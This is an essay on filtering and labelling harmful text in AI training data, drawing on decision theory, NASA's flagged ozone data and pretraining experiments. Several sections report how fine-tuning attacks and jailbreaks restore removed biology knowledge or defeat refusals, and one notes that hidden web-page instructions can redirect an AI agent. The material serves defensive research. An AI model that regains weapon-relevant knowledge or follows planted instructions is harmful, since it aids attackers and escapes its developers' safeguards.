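Suppose the new filter would have kept 2,000 of the 5,850 deleted documents. On those 2,000, it would make 2,000 fewer errors than the old filter if all were harmless, and 2,000 more if all were harmful. That range spans 4,000 errors, or 4% of the dataset, and reading more of the surviving documents would not narrow it.

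Lakkaraju and colleagues get around part of the problem by using differences in leniency between judges. Their method, called contraction, starts with the defendants whom a lenient judge released. The researchers remove those a model rates riskiest until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge, then compare how many of the remaining defendants failed to appear with how many of those the stricter judge released did. A developer could do something similar by running a lenient filter on a random part of the data, though this would still leave out everything the lenient filter deleted.

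Developers also can't count on a statistical correction. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) reports that the standard adjustments for biased samples often fail here, even when the analyst can see everything the decision-maker saw. They fail with a filter that deletes everything above a fixed score because no documents above that score remain to stand in for the deleted ones.

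The two kinds of mistake also harm different people. D'Amour points out that an unpaid loan costs the lender money, while a wrongful refusal mostly hurts the applicant and never appears in the data. Similarly, a filter's misses reach the developer as complaints or bad outputs, while its false positives harm the people who wrote the deleted texts or whom the texts were about. If the developer trains the next filter only on surviving texts with corrected labels, the training data will contain many misses and no false positives, which is likely to make the filter stricter.

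But the comparison with bail is imperfect, because no one can observe what a jailed defendant would have done, whereas someone could have read a document before the filter deleted it. A developer who quarantines flagged documents can still check most of the filter's decisions.

### Why a label is never less informative

Anyone who holds the labelled text can replace each flagged item with a placeholder to produce the marked-removal version, then delete the placeholders to produce the silent-removal version. Neither step can be reversed, because different originals lead to the same result. If two ten-post threads differ only in the sixth post, which is a recipe for toxic gas in one and an obscene joke in the other, silent removal leaves the same nine posts in both.

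The mathematician David Blackwell developed a general theory of such comparisons in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). In his terms, an experiment is anything that yields an observation whose probabilities depend on the true state of the world. One experiment is at least as informative as another if, in every decision problem, a person who sees its result can do at least as well as a person who sees the result of the other. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever someone can simulate the second experiment from the first without knowing the true state. Deleting the flagged items from the labelled text is such a simulation, so the labelled text is at least as informative as the filtered text.

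The 1951 paper proved the converse only for problems with two possible states. Two other mathematicians extended it to any experiment with a finite number of outcomes, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed that restriction. The converse implies that if nobody can reconstruct the labelled text from what remains after filtering, having the labelled text is strictly better for at least one decision.

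Some treatments can't be ranked in general. An unmarked rewrite keeps some of the original post's content but doesn't show that someone intervened, while a placeholder shows the intervention but keeps none of the content. Neither can be derived from the other, so which one is more useful depends on the decision the reader has to make.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a related argument about a single decision-maker. Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Good wanted to explain why people should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson had published a forerunner of the argument in 1931.

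Suppose a developer thinks a filter is equally likely to be good or bad. Keeping a good filter gains 10 points, keeping a bad one loses 10, and replacing it scores 0 either way. Without more evidence, keeping and replacing the filter both have an expected value of 0. The developer could first read a sample of flagged items. The sample has a 20% chance of looking mostly harmless if the filter is good and a 90% chance if it is bad. The developer would replace the filter if the sample looked mostly harmless and keep it otherwise. This plan has an expected value of (0.5 × 0.8 × 10) − (0.5 × 0.1 × 10) = 3.5 points.

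In general, let P(Hᵢ) be the probability of hypothesis i, P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) the probability of seeing evidence k if that hypothesis is true, and uᵢⱼ the value of action j if it is true. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

The decision-maker chooses the best action for each possible piece of evidence on the left side, but has to choose one action for all of them on the right. The left side can't be smaller, because they could choose the same action every time. The two sides are equal only if one action is best whatever the evidence is.

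Good also applied the argument to evidence that people already have on file. Consulting a record counts as an observation, so it is worth doing "provided that the cost is negligible". A store of flagged documents is such a record, and the developer in the example can gain the 3.5 points only if the store exists.

### Where the argument fails

Reading all 5,850 flagged documents at two minutes each would take a reviewer 195 hours, though a sample of 400 would take only about 13. Letting people read flagged items can also harm someone other than the reader, such as a stranger whose home address is in a labelled post. Good's proof doesn't cover this harm because it concerns one person with one set of aims.

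Blackwell's result is also an argument for deletion. It applies to every decision problem, so a labelled thread is never less useful than one with the item deleted, even to a reader who wants to poison a neighbour. Whether to keep a flagged item therefore depends on who will see it, which is the reason for restricting access to a quarantine.

Good's proof also requires that looking does not change what the decision depends on, as Ahmed and Salow explain in *Don't Look Now*. A web page with hidden instructions for an AI agent can violate this condition, since reading the page may change what the agent does next. Pretraining violates it too, because a model that learns to predict the words of a recipe also gets better at writing them.

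The simulation argument assumes that someone can delete the flagged items and carry on as if they had never been there. A program can do this before anyone reads the text, but a person can't after reading a graphic description, and a model can't easily do so after training. For these readers, a label is useful only if it comes before the content and lets them skip it.

Good also assumes that people revise their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Ahmed and Salow cite work by the economist John Geanakoplos showing that Good's result can fail when people process evidence badly, for instance by forgetting it or by taking a signal at face value. Readers can easily make the second mistake with safety labels. In the 100,000-document example, a flag should raise a reader's estimate that a document is harmful from 1% to 15.4%. If the reader also knows the topic, the correct figure is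 18.5% for topic A and 6.1% for topic B.

A reader who takes every flag at face value would conclude that 4.9% of the documents on topic A and 14.8% of those on topic B are harmful, when the true figure is 1% for both. After silent removal, the same reader would find that about 0.1% of the documents on each topic are harmful. That is too low, but it doesn't make topic B look three times as dangerous as topic A. For a careless reader, a biased label can therefore be worse than silent removal. Publishing the filter's error rates for each topic would help, but only if readers use them.

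The same problem can affect statistical models. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* argues that extra data can make a model's predictions worse when the recorded outcome is a biased stand-in for the real one. This challenges the common view that extra data can only help because the model will discard whatever is useless. For example, a model trained to predict flags would learn to treat topic B itself as a sign of harm, and a test against the same flags would make this look like an improvement.

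Ahmed and Salow also describe a case in which the reader does nothing careless. Someone glances at an unnumbered clock whose single hand has 60 possible positions, and can only place the hand to within one position. If it points to 53, the person learns only that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so a bet that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar on an even number looks attractive, but it loses because 53 is odd. If the hand points to an even number, the same reasoning leads to a losing bet on odd, so anyone who knows this in advance should decide about the bet without looking at the clock.

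The case depends on the person not knowing exactly what they have learned, and Ahmed and Salow accept that philosophers dispute whether evidence can work this way. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, also rejects Good's conclusion as a general rule. For safety labels, though, the ordinary failures matter much more, because most readers can tell what a label says, even if they trust it too much.

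### The ozone readings that NASA flagged

In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their Halley Bay station had fallen sharply in the southern spring. NASA had been measuring ozone from its Nimbus-7 satellite since 1978 but, according to a popular story, missed the ozone hole because its software discarded the low readings as errors. *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, teaching material from the Lawrence Hall of Science, tells students that the scientists instructed the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range.

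The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim asked NASA about the story and published the reply in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). Richard McPeters, who led the team that processed the data, wrote that the software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone, as possible errors because no one had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983. It never simply threw data away, he wrote. He traced the myth to a colleague who had given a wrong answer on a television programme.

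Pawan Bhartia, who had also worked on the data, gave a fuller account with McPeters in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018). The software calculated the amount of ozone by comparing each measurement with a set of standard profiles, which covered only 200 to 650 units. It couldn't reliably process values far outside that range, so it flagged them. In mid-1984, when the team processed the data for October 1983, the number of flags rose suddenly. They then checked the satellite data against the ground station at the South Pole, which was mistakenly reporting a normal 300 units because its operators had used the wrong wavelengths.

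New data from the South Pole in October 1984 confirmed the satellite's readings. That December the team submitted a summary for a conference in Prague the following August, so Farman's paper came out first. In October 1983 Farman's co-author Jonathan Shanklin had already written to NASA asking whether its satellites could confirm the low values, but the letter went to a centre that didn't handle the satellite data.

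McPeters and Bhartia were defending their own work, but the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, also concludes that the team noticed the low readings before Farman published, and links to the summary it submitted. Farman was much more critical. In an oral history that a reader quotes below Schmidt's article, he says that NASA was flagging something like 70% of the October data while "no-one was looking at it". He thought the software should have reported how much data it was setting aside each month, but he also says that "at least they didn't delete it".

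Farman and NASA agreed that the readings survived but disagreed about how soon anyone paid attention to the flags. The flags did not prevent the delay, which Schmidt blames mainly on poor communication between research groups, but they did let NASA go back to the readings. In August 1986, NASA published a new analysis using profiles that covered lower ozone levels. It showed the long decline over Antarctica and agreed with the low values from Halley Bay.

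## Deleting flagged text before pretraining

The case for keeping flagged items fails when they change the system that processes them, and pretraining is the clearest example because the model learns from the text. Several teams have trained otherwise identical models with and without the flagged text, which gives direct evidence of what deletion prevents and what is lost. The evidence favours deleting text that contains specialised knowledge, but it favours deleting abusive language much less clearly.

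### Knowledge a model never learned

Most safety training starts after pretraining. Developers teach the base model to refuse certain requests, or use "unlearning" to try to scramble what it knows about a subject. Rathi and Radford argue that neither removes the underlying ability, because pretraining builds abilities indiscriminately and later training mostly affects which of them the model shows. Someone who can only chat with the model may get around a refusal with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat the safety training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that when someone has the weights, existing defences consistently fail within a few hundred steps of further training.

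An attacker can't recover material that a model never learned. They must find the dangerous text and teach it to the model, which may take the expertise they wanted the model to provide. This argument assumes that the filter catches nearly everything, that the model can't work out the missing facts from what remains, and that nobody gives it those facts later.

A short 2021 essay, *Filtering vs finetuning*, doubted the second assumption. It gave the example of a user asking a model trained without racist documents to write an essay defending a racist thesis. A model that generalises well could infer what the user wants from related text, so *Filtering vs finetuning* predicted that filtering would become less effective as models improved. It recommended letting the model learn about racism and then teaching it to argue back, as a parent would with a child.

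### Training the same model twice

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested deleting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier scored each document for harm, and the team removed those above a threshold. They added documents from a larger pool so that the filtered dataset had as many as the unfiltered one. They then trained one model from scratch on each dataset and gave both models the same tests.

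The refill makes the comparison fair, since a model trained on less text may do worse for that reason alone. It also removes one of the last signs of a silent deletion. In the earlier example, anyone who knew the dataset originally had 100,000 documents could see that 5,850 were missing, but a refill would bring the count back to 100,000.

The weapons test used multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. Guessing gives an accuracy of 25%. The unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%. Chen and colleagues measure the effect by how far each model exceeds chance:

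(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67

The filter therefore cut the above-chance part of the score by a third. Each accuracy has a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points, so the reduction could be anywhere from 25% to 41%. If every question is either answered from knowledge or guessed at random, the share answered from knowledge fell from 11.6% to 7.7%. The filtered model showed no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or harmless chemistry and biology. At other thresholds, the mathematics results varied without a clear pattern.

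This is a modest effect on a mid-sized model that knew little about the subject to begin with. The result about the choice of filter is more surprising. The team had no labelled documents for comparing classifiers, so it had Claude write some. Answers to ordinary science questions served as harmless examples, and answers to WMDP questions as harmful ones. A large model prompted with a written definition of harm scored best on these, with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller classifier, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94.

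The large model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team used the small classifier for the full scan and tried adding the large one as a second step. This two-step filter failed, and the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than the unfiltered one. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that labelled examples convey what makes a text harmful better than a prompt can. The small classifier alone produced the one-third reduction. Even if a developer publishes a filter's F1 score on synthetic text, that score can therefore be a poor guide to how the filter affects a model.

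Chen and colleagues also object to labelling this kind of text. They argue that conditional training still teaches a model the harmful knowledge, so a jailbreak might extract it.

### Resistance to later training

Chen and colleagues left open how much of the deleted knowledge an attacker could restore by fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They tried to remove knowledge of biology that is harmless in itself but close to what someone would need for a biological weapon.

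The filter has two stages. A language model first extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology, and a program searched the training data for them. About 92% of documents passed because they contained too few of these terms. The filter could then send the rest to a classifier that judged what each text was about. Because the classifier read so few documents, it used about 0.83% of the computation needed to train the model. A full run of the filter took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

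For one model, the team filtered with the word list alone, which deleted 8.42% of documents from the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% from the more specialised final phase. For another, the team ran the classifier on the documents the word list had flagged in the final phase and deleted only those the classifier also flagged, or 4.96% of documents. By the classifier's standard, nearly half of the word list's flags in that phase were false positives. O'Brien and colleagues accepted over-filtering to miss as little as possible. They found no loss of general ability but acknowledge that deleting so much text may have effects that standard tests don't detect.

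They also found that WMDP can overstate a model's knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of its biology questions right. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the alternatives. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this version.

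Such shortcuts may have affected Anthropic's result too. If, for example, shortcuts alone would have given both of its models 29%, the filter would have removed about 62% of the score above that level, rather than 33%.

O'Brien and colleagues next trained their models on 305 million tokens of text about the risky biology, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training far better than models protected by circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking quickly, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

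The attack took about 17 hours on two chips and used roughly 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is not much, and that an attacker who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training material. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and text that would help someone build a weapon should be harder to assemble. It is not known how much of this text an attacker would need.

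Deletion offers no such protection when someone gives the model the information directly. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. When given the abstract, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstracts, so the two defences complement each other, but fine-tuning combined with supplied text overcame the defences of every model.

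O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with access to such a paper could read it without the model's help. They even see an advantage for a company that keeps its weights private, because it could store sensitive material in a database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. This would be a form of quarantine, keeping the knowledge out of the model itself but available to people with a good reason to use it.

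The team also tried replacing true information with false by having Claude rewrite the risky documents with errors, some subtle and some obvious, and adding the rewrites to the training data. This worked no better than deletion and often raised the filtered models' scores. The false documents may have taught the models the subject's vocabulary, making the answers easier to guess. An unmarked rewrite can therefore be worse than deletion even for the developer's own purpose.

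### Deleting documents, masking words and hiding words

O'Brien and colleagues judged whole documents, but a model can also learn from fragments within them. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases quoted in a few of its English training documents.

Rathi and Radford compared deleting whole documents with two ways of filtering individual tokens. The first, loss masking, leaves flagged tokens in view as context but does not train the model to predict them. The second replaces each flagged token with a visible "hidden" marker, which the model is not trained to predict either. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

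They express the result as a compute slowdown. Suppose a filtered model, trained with an amount of computation C, reaches a loss of L on medical text. If an unfiltered model needs only C₀(L) to reach the same loss, then

slowdown = C / C₀(L)

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document deletion and more than 7,000-fold with hidden tokens. The model trained with hidden tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation. The slowdown grew with model size, contrary to what *Filtering vs finetuning* predicted. But the largest models had only 1.8 billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn from the few passages a filter misses or from examples in a prompt.

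On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. They did slightly worse in biology and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. A language model judged the token-filtered models' answers to common health questions to be at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Some answers were repetitive nonsense, and others were fluent but false, including one that called dry lips a possible symptom of cancer. A model may not detect that it lacks knowledge of a subject, so the person asking may get a wrong answer with no hint that anything is missing.

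The team also measured how much medical text an attacker would need to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one. The table compares this with the amount needed to reverse RMU, a leading unlearning method. The table's last column shows what happened when the researchers later trained the models to refuse medical questions.

| Treatment | Text needed to restore medicine, compared with RMU | Effect of refusal training |
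|---|---|---|
| Document deletion | 1.5 times | Refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones |
| Loss masking | 3 times | Refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered model |
| Hidden tokens | 13 times | Refused twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model |

Deleting documents had much less effect here than in O'Brien's experiment, where it lasted more than ten times as long as the other defences. The studies used different unlearning methods and different measures of recovery, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The subject probably matters too, because remarks about illness and treatment are scattered across the web, while the laboratory techniques in O'Brien's study appear mostly in specialised documents that a filter can delete whole.

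Token filtering worked better than document filtering, even though its classifier was less accurate (an F1 score of 0.89, against 0.94 for the document classifier). When the researchers flipped some of the token labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Lowering the threshold partly made up for a poor classifier, because it removed nearly all the medical text and left enough of the rest for a large model to learn from, but the model did worse on everything else.

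### Refusing questions about a missing subject

A model with no knowledge of a dangerous subject should still recognise questions about it and refuse to answer them. To test this, Rathi and Radford took 1.8-billion-parameter models they had already trained to chat and gave them examples of common health questions paired with one-sentence refusals, and of ordinary requests paired with normal answers. They then tested the models on new questions of both kinds.

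The model trained with hidden tokens refused twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford think it had an easier distinction to learn, because it could recognize medical questions by the words it was never trained on, while an unfiltered model has to learn what medical questions have in common.

The same explanation may account for the poor result of document deletion, although the researchers did not test this. A document filter leaves scattered medical words in the texts it keeps, so some medical words become familiar to the model, and unfamiliarity no longer cleanly separates medicine from everything else. Loss masking may have a similar effect, because the model still sees the flagged words as context.

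But unfamiliar vocabulary doesn't help a model distinguish one deleted subject from another. Rathi and Radford tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. The probes distinguished medical from non-medical words almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, and the gap shrank as the models grew. They were much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, because the filtered models hadn't been trained on the vocabulary of either. A developer who deletes both subjects can therefore train a model to refuse medical questions in general, but will find it hard to make the model refuse questions about one subject and handle the other differently.

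The experiment can't show that the visible marker caused the better refusals, because document deletion silently removes whole texts, while the hidden-token treatment removes single words and marks the gaps. The comparison did not include a model trained on text with single words removed and no marker left. Such a model would have had as little training on the medical words as the hidden-token model, so if Rathi and Radford's explanation is right, it might have learned to refuse equally well.

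### Removing toxic language

Filters for toxic language have produced less encouraging results. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two public datasets. Some versions left out every document that Perspective scored above a toxicity threshold. Models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic language but were also the worst at recognising toxicity, even after fine-tuning for that task.

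The strictest filter removed 39% of C4 and lowered performance on question-answering tests by 2.7% on average. Longpre and colleagues did not refill the dataset, so the model had less text to learn from. That can't fully explain the drop, because a quality filter that removed 9% of the same dataset raised performance by 2.5%. Removing the least toxic 8% raised it by 1.7% and produced the model that best recognized toxicity on every test.

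Toxic text can also be well written. Books scored higher than most other sources for writing quality, but also for toxicity, because they often contain strong language and erotic scenes. A toxicity filter will therefore remove some of the best writing in a dataset.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, avoided the problem of lost text by adding toxic material instead of deleting it. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of text from C4. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, so that these made up between 0% and 25% of each version's training data. Versions trained on more 4chan posts were better at recognising toxicity.

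Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. A network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so some of them must share directions in its internal space. If vᵢ is the direction of concept i, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is

Eᵢ = maxⱼ |vᵢ · vⱼ|, for j ≠ i

A value of 0 means the concept's direction overlaps with no other, and 1 means it coincides with another concept's direction or points exactly the opposite way. In a toy network with 12 patterns and only four dimensions, patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than common ones, and adding examples of the rare patterns reduced their entanglement. If toxicity works the same way, a model trained on little toxic text will entangle toxicity with unrelated concepts, and trying to suppress it will damage those concepts too.

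The researchers tested this with steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text. The table shows toxicity scores out of 100 on two sets of prompts, and the loss on ordinary web text. Lower is better for every measure.

| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
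| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on some 4chan data was more toxic than the C4 model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the weakly steered C4 model and lost almost no general ability. On ToxiGen, it was also less toxic than the strongly steered C4 model. Strong steering reduced its toxicity further but made it considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. The benefit began to shrink when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data.

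The advantage depended on the method used to reduce the model's toxicity. Adding 10% 4chan data lowered the ToxiGen score from 38.9 to 27.5 with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, but only from 39.3 to 37.6 with ordinary fine-tuning. The 4chan models had also read more text, and the researchers tested only one very small model. An attack meant to force harmful answers succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts against the strongly steered C4 model and 38.5% against the strongly steered 4chan model, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

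### Fields of knowledge and manners of speech

O'Brien and colleagues suggest why the two groups of studies reached different results. Scientific facts are precise, and a model learns them from a small part of its training data. If a filter deletes that part, the model can't easily reconstruct them. Toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests are propensities, or ways of behaving, that don't require precise knowledge. A model can learn them from many kinds of text, and it may need to understand them to avoid them.

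As a partial test, the team attacked models from *Safety Pretraining*, whose developers had filtered out harmful content in general. The filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. Rathi and Radford also point out that deleting medical text removes most of the field's specialist words, but an insult may consist of ordinary words that the model has read thousands of times in harmless sentences, with no unfamiliar ones to serve as a warning sign.

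The explanation fits the results, but O'Brien and colleagues present it as a hypothesis. None of these studies compared removing a field of knowledge with removing a manner of speech in otherwise identical models, and the studies differ in size, filters and tests. Some harmful material contains both. A guide to defrauding elderly people, for example, includes facts about banking and a way of talking that wins their trust.

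Image generators are a further test of deletion because they can assemble a violent picture from harmless parts. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same generator on datasets of about eight million images with different shares of unsafe ones. With no unsafe images in the training data, 16.6% of the model's pictures were unsafe. This rose to 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, and to 26.4% when 9.6% were. The differences appeared only with the nine tenths of test prompts that were designed to provoke unsafe pictures. With ordinary prompts, about 1% of every model's pictures were unsafe.

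Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality, so the trade-off that Longpre and colleagues found for text did not appear here. But even after the team deleted every image that any of four safety classifiers had flagged, 13.6% of the pictures the model generated were unsafe. Fine-tuning the filtered model on entirely safe photographs then raised that rate by 8.7 percentage points. In contrast, O'Brien and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning in biology did not restore what filtering had removed. The difference supports their distinction, since the image generator had never lost the ability to combine what it knew.

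Friedrich and colleagues also found that the share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. When 96,000 unsafe images were mixed into eight million, 20.6% of the pictures the model generated were unsafe, compared with 26.2% when the same images were mixed into one million. If this holds for other kinds of data, a refill both makes experiments fair and dilutes whatever the filter missed.

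Hacking is harder to classify because it depends on programming skills that developers want to keep. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed cyberattack material from training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so most of the gain survived the removal. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot built the new model on the same base as the old one and changed mainly the later training. The result is therefore little evidence of what deletion before pretraining would have done.

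Some current filters still aim at broad categories. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes filters for sexual content and personal data, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future models. The case for deletion is stronger for personal data. A precise fact such as a home address may appear in only a handful of documents, and a model that never read it has little chance of guessing it. The experiments on toxicity suggest that deleting sexual content may make a model less able to recognise what it is supposed to avoid.

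### The price of lost text

The harm from false positives also depends on how much text a developer can spare. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested five quality filters, which remove text that is repetitive, badly formed or unlike good writing. Applied to a sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, the filters kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. Small models learned more from the filtered versions, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained on it for long enough.

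Mohri and colleagues measured how well the models predicted ordinary text, not whether they were safe, so their results are not evidence against safety filters. The results suggest that mistakenly deleting harmless text will hurt models more as computing power grows and fresh text runs short, which would favour filters that remove single words or passages over those that delete whole documents. But the computation needed to benefit from unfiltered text may be enormous. The team estimates that training on a full collection of 240 trillion tokens would begin to beat training on a filtered version only at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations.

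In another experiment, Mohri and colleagues added documents whose words they had shuffled into random order, and sufficiently large models still improved. They suggest that a model can learn something about France and Paris just from seeing the two names in the same shuffled document. A large model might also learn about a deleted subject from the fragments that a safety filter leaves behind, though Rathi and Radford saw no sign of this in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters.

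## Keeping flagged text in pretraining under a label

Models trained on little abusive text were worse at recognising abuse, which is a reason to label such text instead of deleting it. The usual method is conditional training, in which developers mark each passage as good or bad and later ask the model only for the good kind. In small experiments, this makes a model's ordinary output far less harmful, with little loss of ability. It protects much less against someone who wants harmful output and can change the model.

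### How conditional training works

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared conditional training with deletion. They split each document into segments, mostly single sentences, and scored each segment with a reward that was higher for better text. For toxicity, the reward was minus the probability of toxicity according to Detoxify, a public classifier. For conditional training, they put a "good" token before each segment whose reward reached a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest.

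Let π(x) be the probability that the model assigns to a document. Training maximises one of these quantities, added up over all documents:

- plain training: log π(x)
- filtering: log π(x) if the average reward of the document's segments is above t, and 0 if not
- conditional training: log π(c¹, x¹, c², x², …)

The zero in the second line means that the model learns nothing from a deleted document. In the third line every segment counts, and each one contributes two terms:

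log π(cⁱ | everything before) + log π(xⁱ | cⁱ, everything before)

The first term trains the model to predict whether the next segment will be good or bad, and the second trains it to predict the segment's words given that label. To generate text, the developer supplies the good token, and the model continues from there.

A model with plain training reproduces the mixture it has read:

π(x) = P(good) π(x | good) + P(bad) π(x | bad)

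Filtering aims to teach the model only π(x | good). Conditional training teaches it both π(x | good) and π(x | bad), then uses only the first to generate text. With the same labels and unlimited data, the two methods would produce the same text. But data are limited, and bad segments also contain grammar, vocabulary and facts that are useful for writing good ones. A model that has learned both distributions can also classify text, because the higher a text's probability after the bad token relative to the good one, the more likely it is to be bad.

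### Conditional training compared with deletion

Korbak and colleagues trained models of 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens. They tried to suppress toxic language, personal information such as names and email addresses, and Python code that breaks the language's official style guide. They repeated the surviving documents in the filtered training data until it had as many tokens as the other models' data. They then generated 4,096 short texts from each model and rated them with the scorer that had labelled the training data.

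The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after plain training and 0.0011 after conditional training, about a thirteenth as much. Filtering ranked first or second on every task among the five methods tested, and it beat conditional training on code style.

Filtering cost more in ability, however. As a rough measure of ability, the team calculated how far each model's predictions were from those of GPT-3, a much larger model, or of a related model for code:

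D ≈ average of log [p(x) / π(x)] over texts x written by the larger model

Here p(x) is the probability that the larger model gives its own text, so D is high when the small model assigns that text low probability. On personal information and code style, filtering increased D more than any other method. But on HumanEval, a programming test, only filtering matched plain training in the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that D favours models trained in the same way as GPT-3, without safety measures.

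The comparison isn't quite fair to deletion, because the filter removed whole documents while the labels applied to single sentences or lines of code. Rathi and Radford later found that deleting smaller units does less damage to neighbouring knowledge, so some of the labels' advantage may have come from the size of the unit. The comparison also used Detoxify for both labelling and testing, so toxic text that Detoxify misses doesn't show up in the scores.

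Labels worked better the earlier they started. For personal information, the final score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 when they began halfway through training, and 0.0023 when they covered only the last tenth.

The team also had another language model write prompts intended to provoke bad output, over ten rounds. Conditional training and filtering were generally the most robust, but every model's scores kept getting worse, with no sign of levelling off. A method that directly lowers the probability of bad text was the most robust against toxicity but the least robust for personal information.

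Google soon used a similar method in PaLM 2, its 2023 language model. According to Korbak and colleagues, only a fraction of the model's pretraining data had control tokens, but it still achieved good results on toxicity.

### Rewriting, refusals and moral education

*Safety Pretraining* tested a broader recipe on models with 1.7 billion parameters. Maini and colleagues started with the safest web text and added rewritten versions of text with harm scores of 1 to 3. They used a version of Meta's Llama to rewrite the text, with 12 prompts for formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures, which produced over 100 billion tokens. They then added the refusal dialogues made from the most harmful text, and finally articles that recast those dialogues to explain why the requests were wrong, which they called "moral education".

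After ordinary safety training, these differences almost disappeared. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils, was 1.6% for the model pretrained on raw text and 0.7% for the one pretrained on the new data. High refusal rates at this stage are therefore weak evidence of how a developer treated the pretraining text. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, gives a rate of 88.9% for refusing or redirecting harmful requests, but Beam's safety fine-tuning could account for that regardless of what the company deleted.

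The differences appeared when the team fine-tuned the models on school mathematics. The material is harmless, but training on it can make a model less likely to refuse.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Raw text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewrites | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 23.0% |
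| Full recipe, with tag-guided decoding | 8.4% |

Two of these figures vary within or between versions of the paper. The text of the April 2025 preprint gives 20.0% for moral education, but both of its charts show 23.0%. The abstract of the final version, published at the AI conference NeurIPS, gives 8.4% for the full recipe, while the preprint's chart shows 8.3%.

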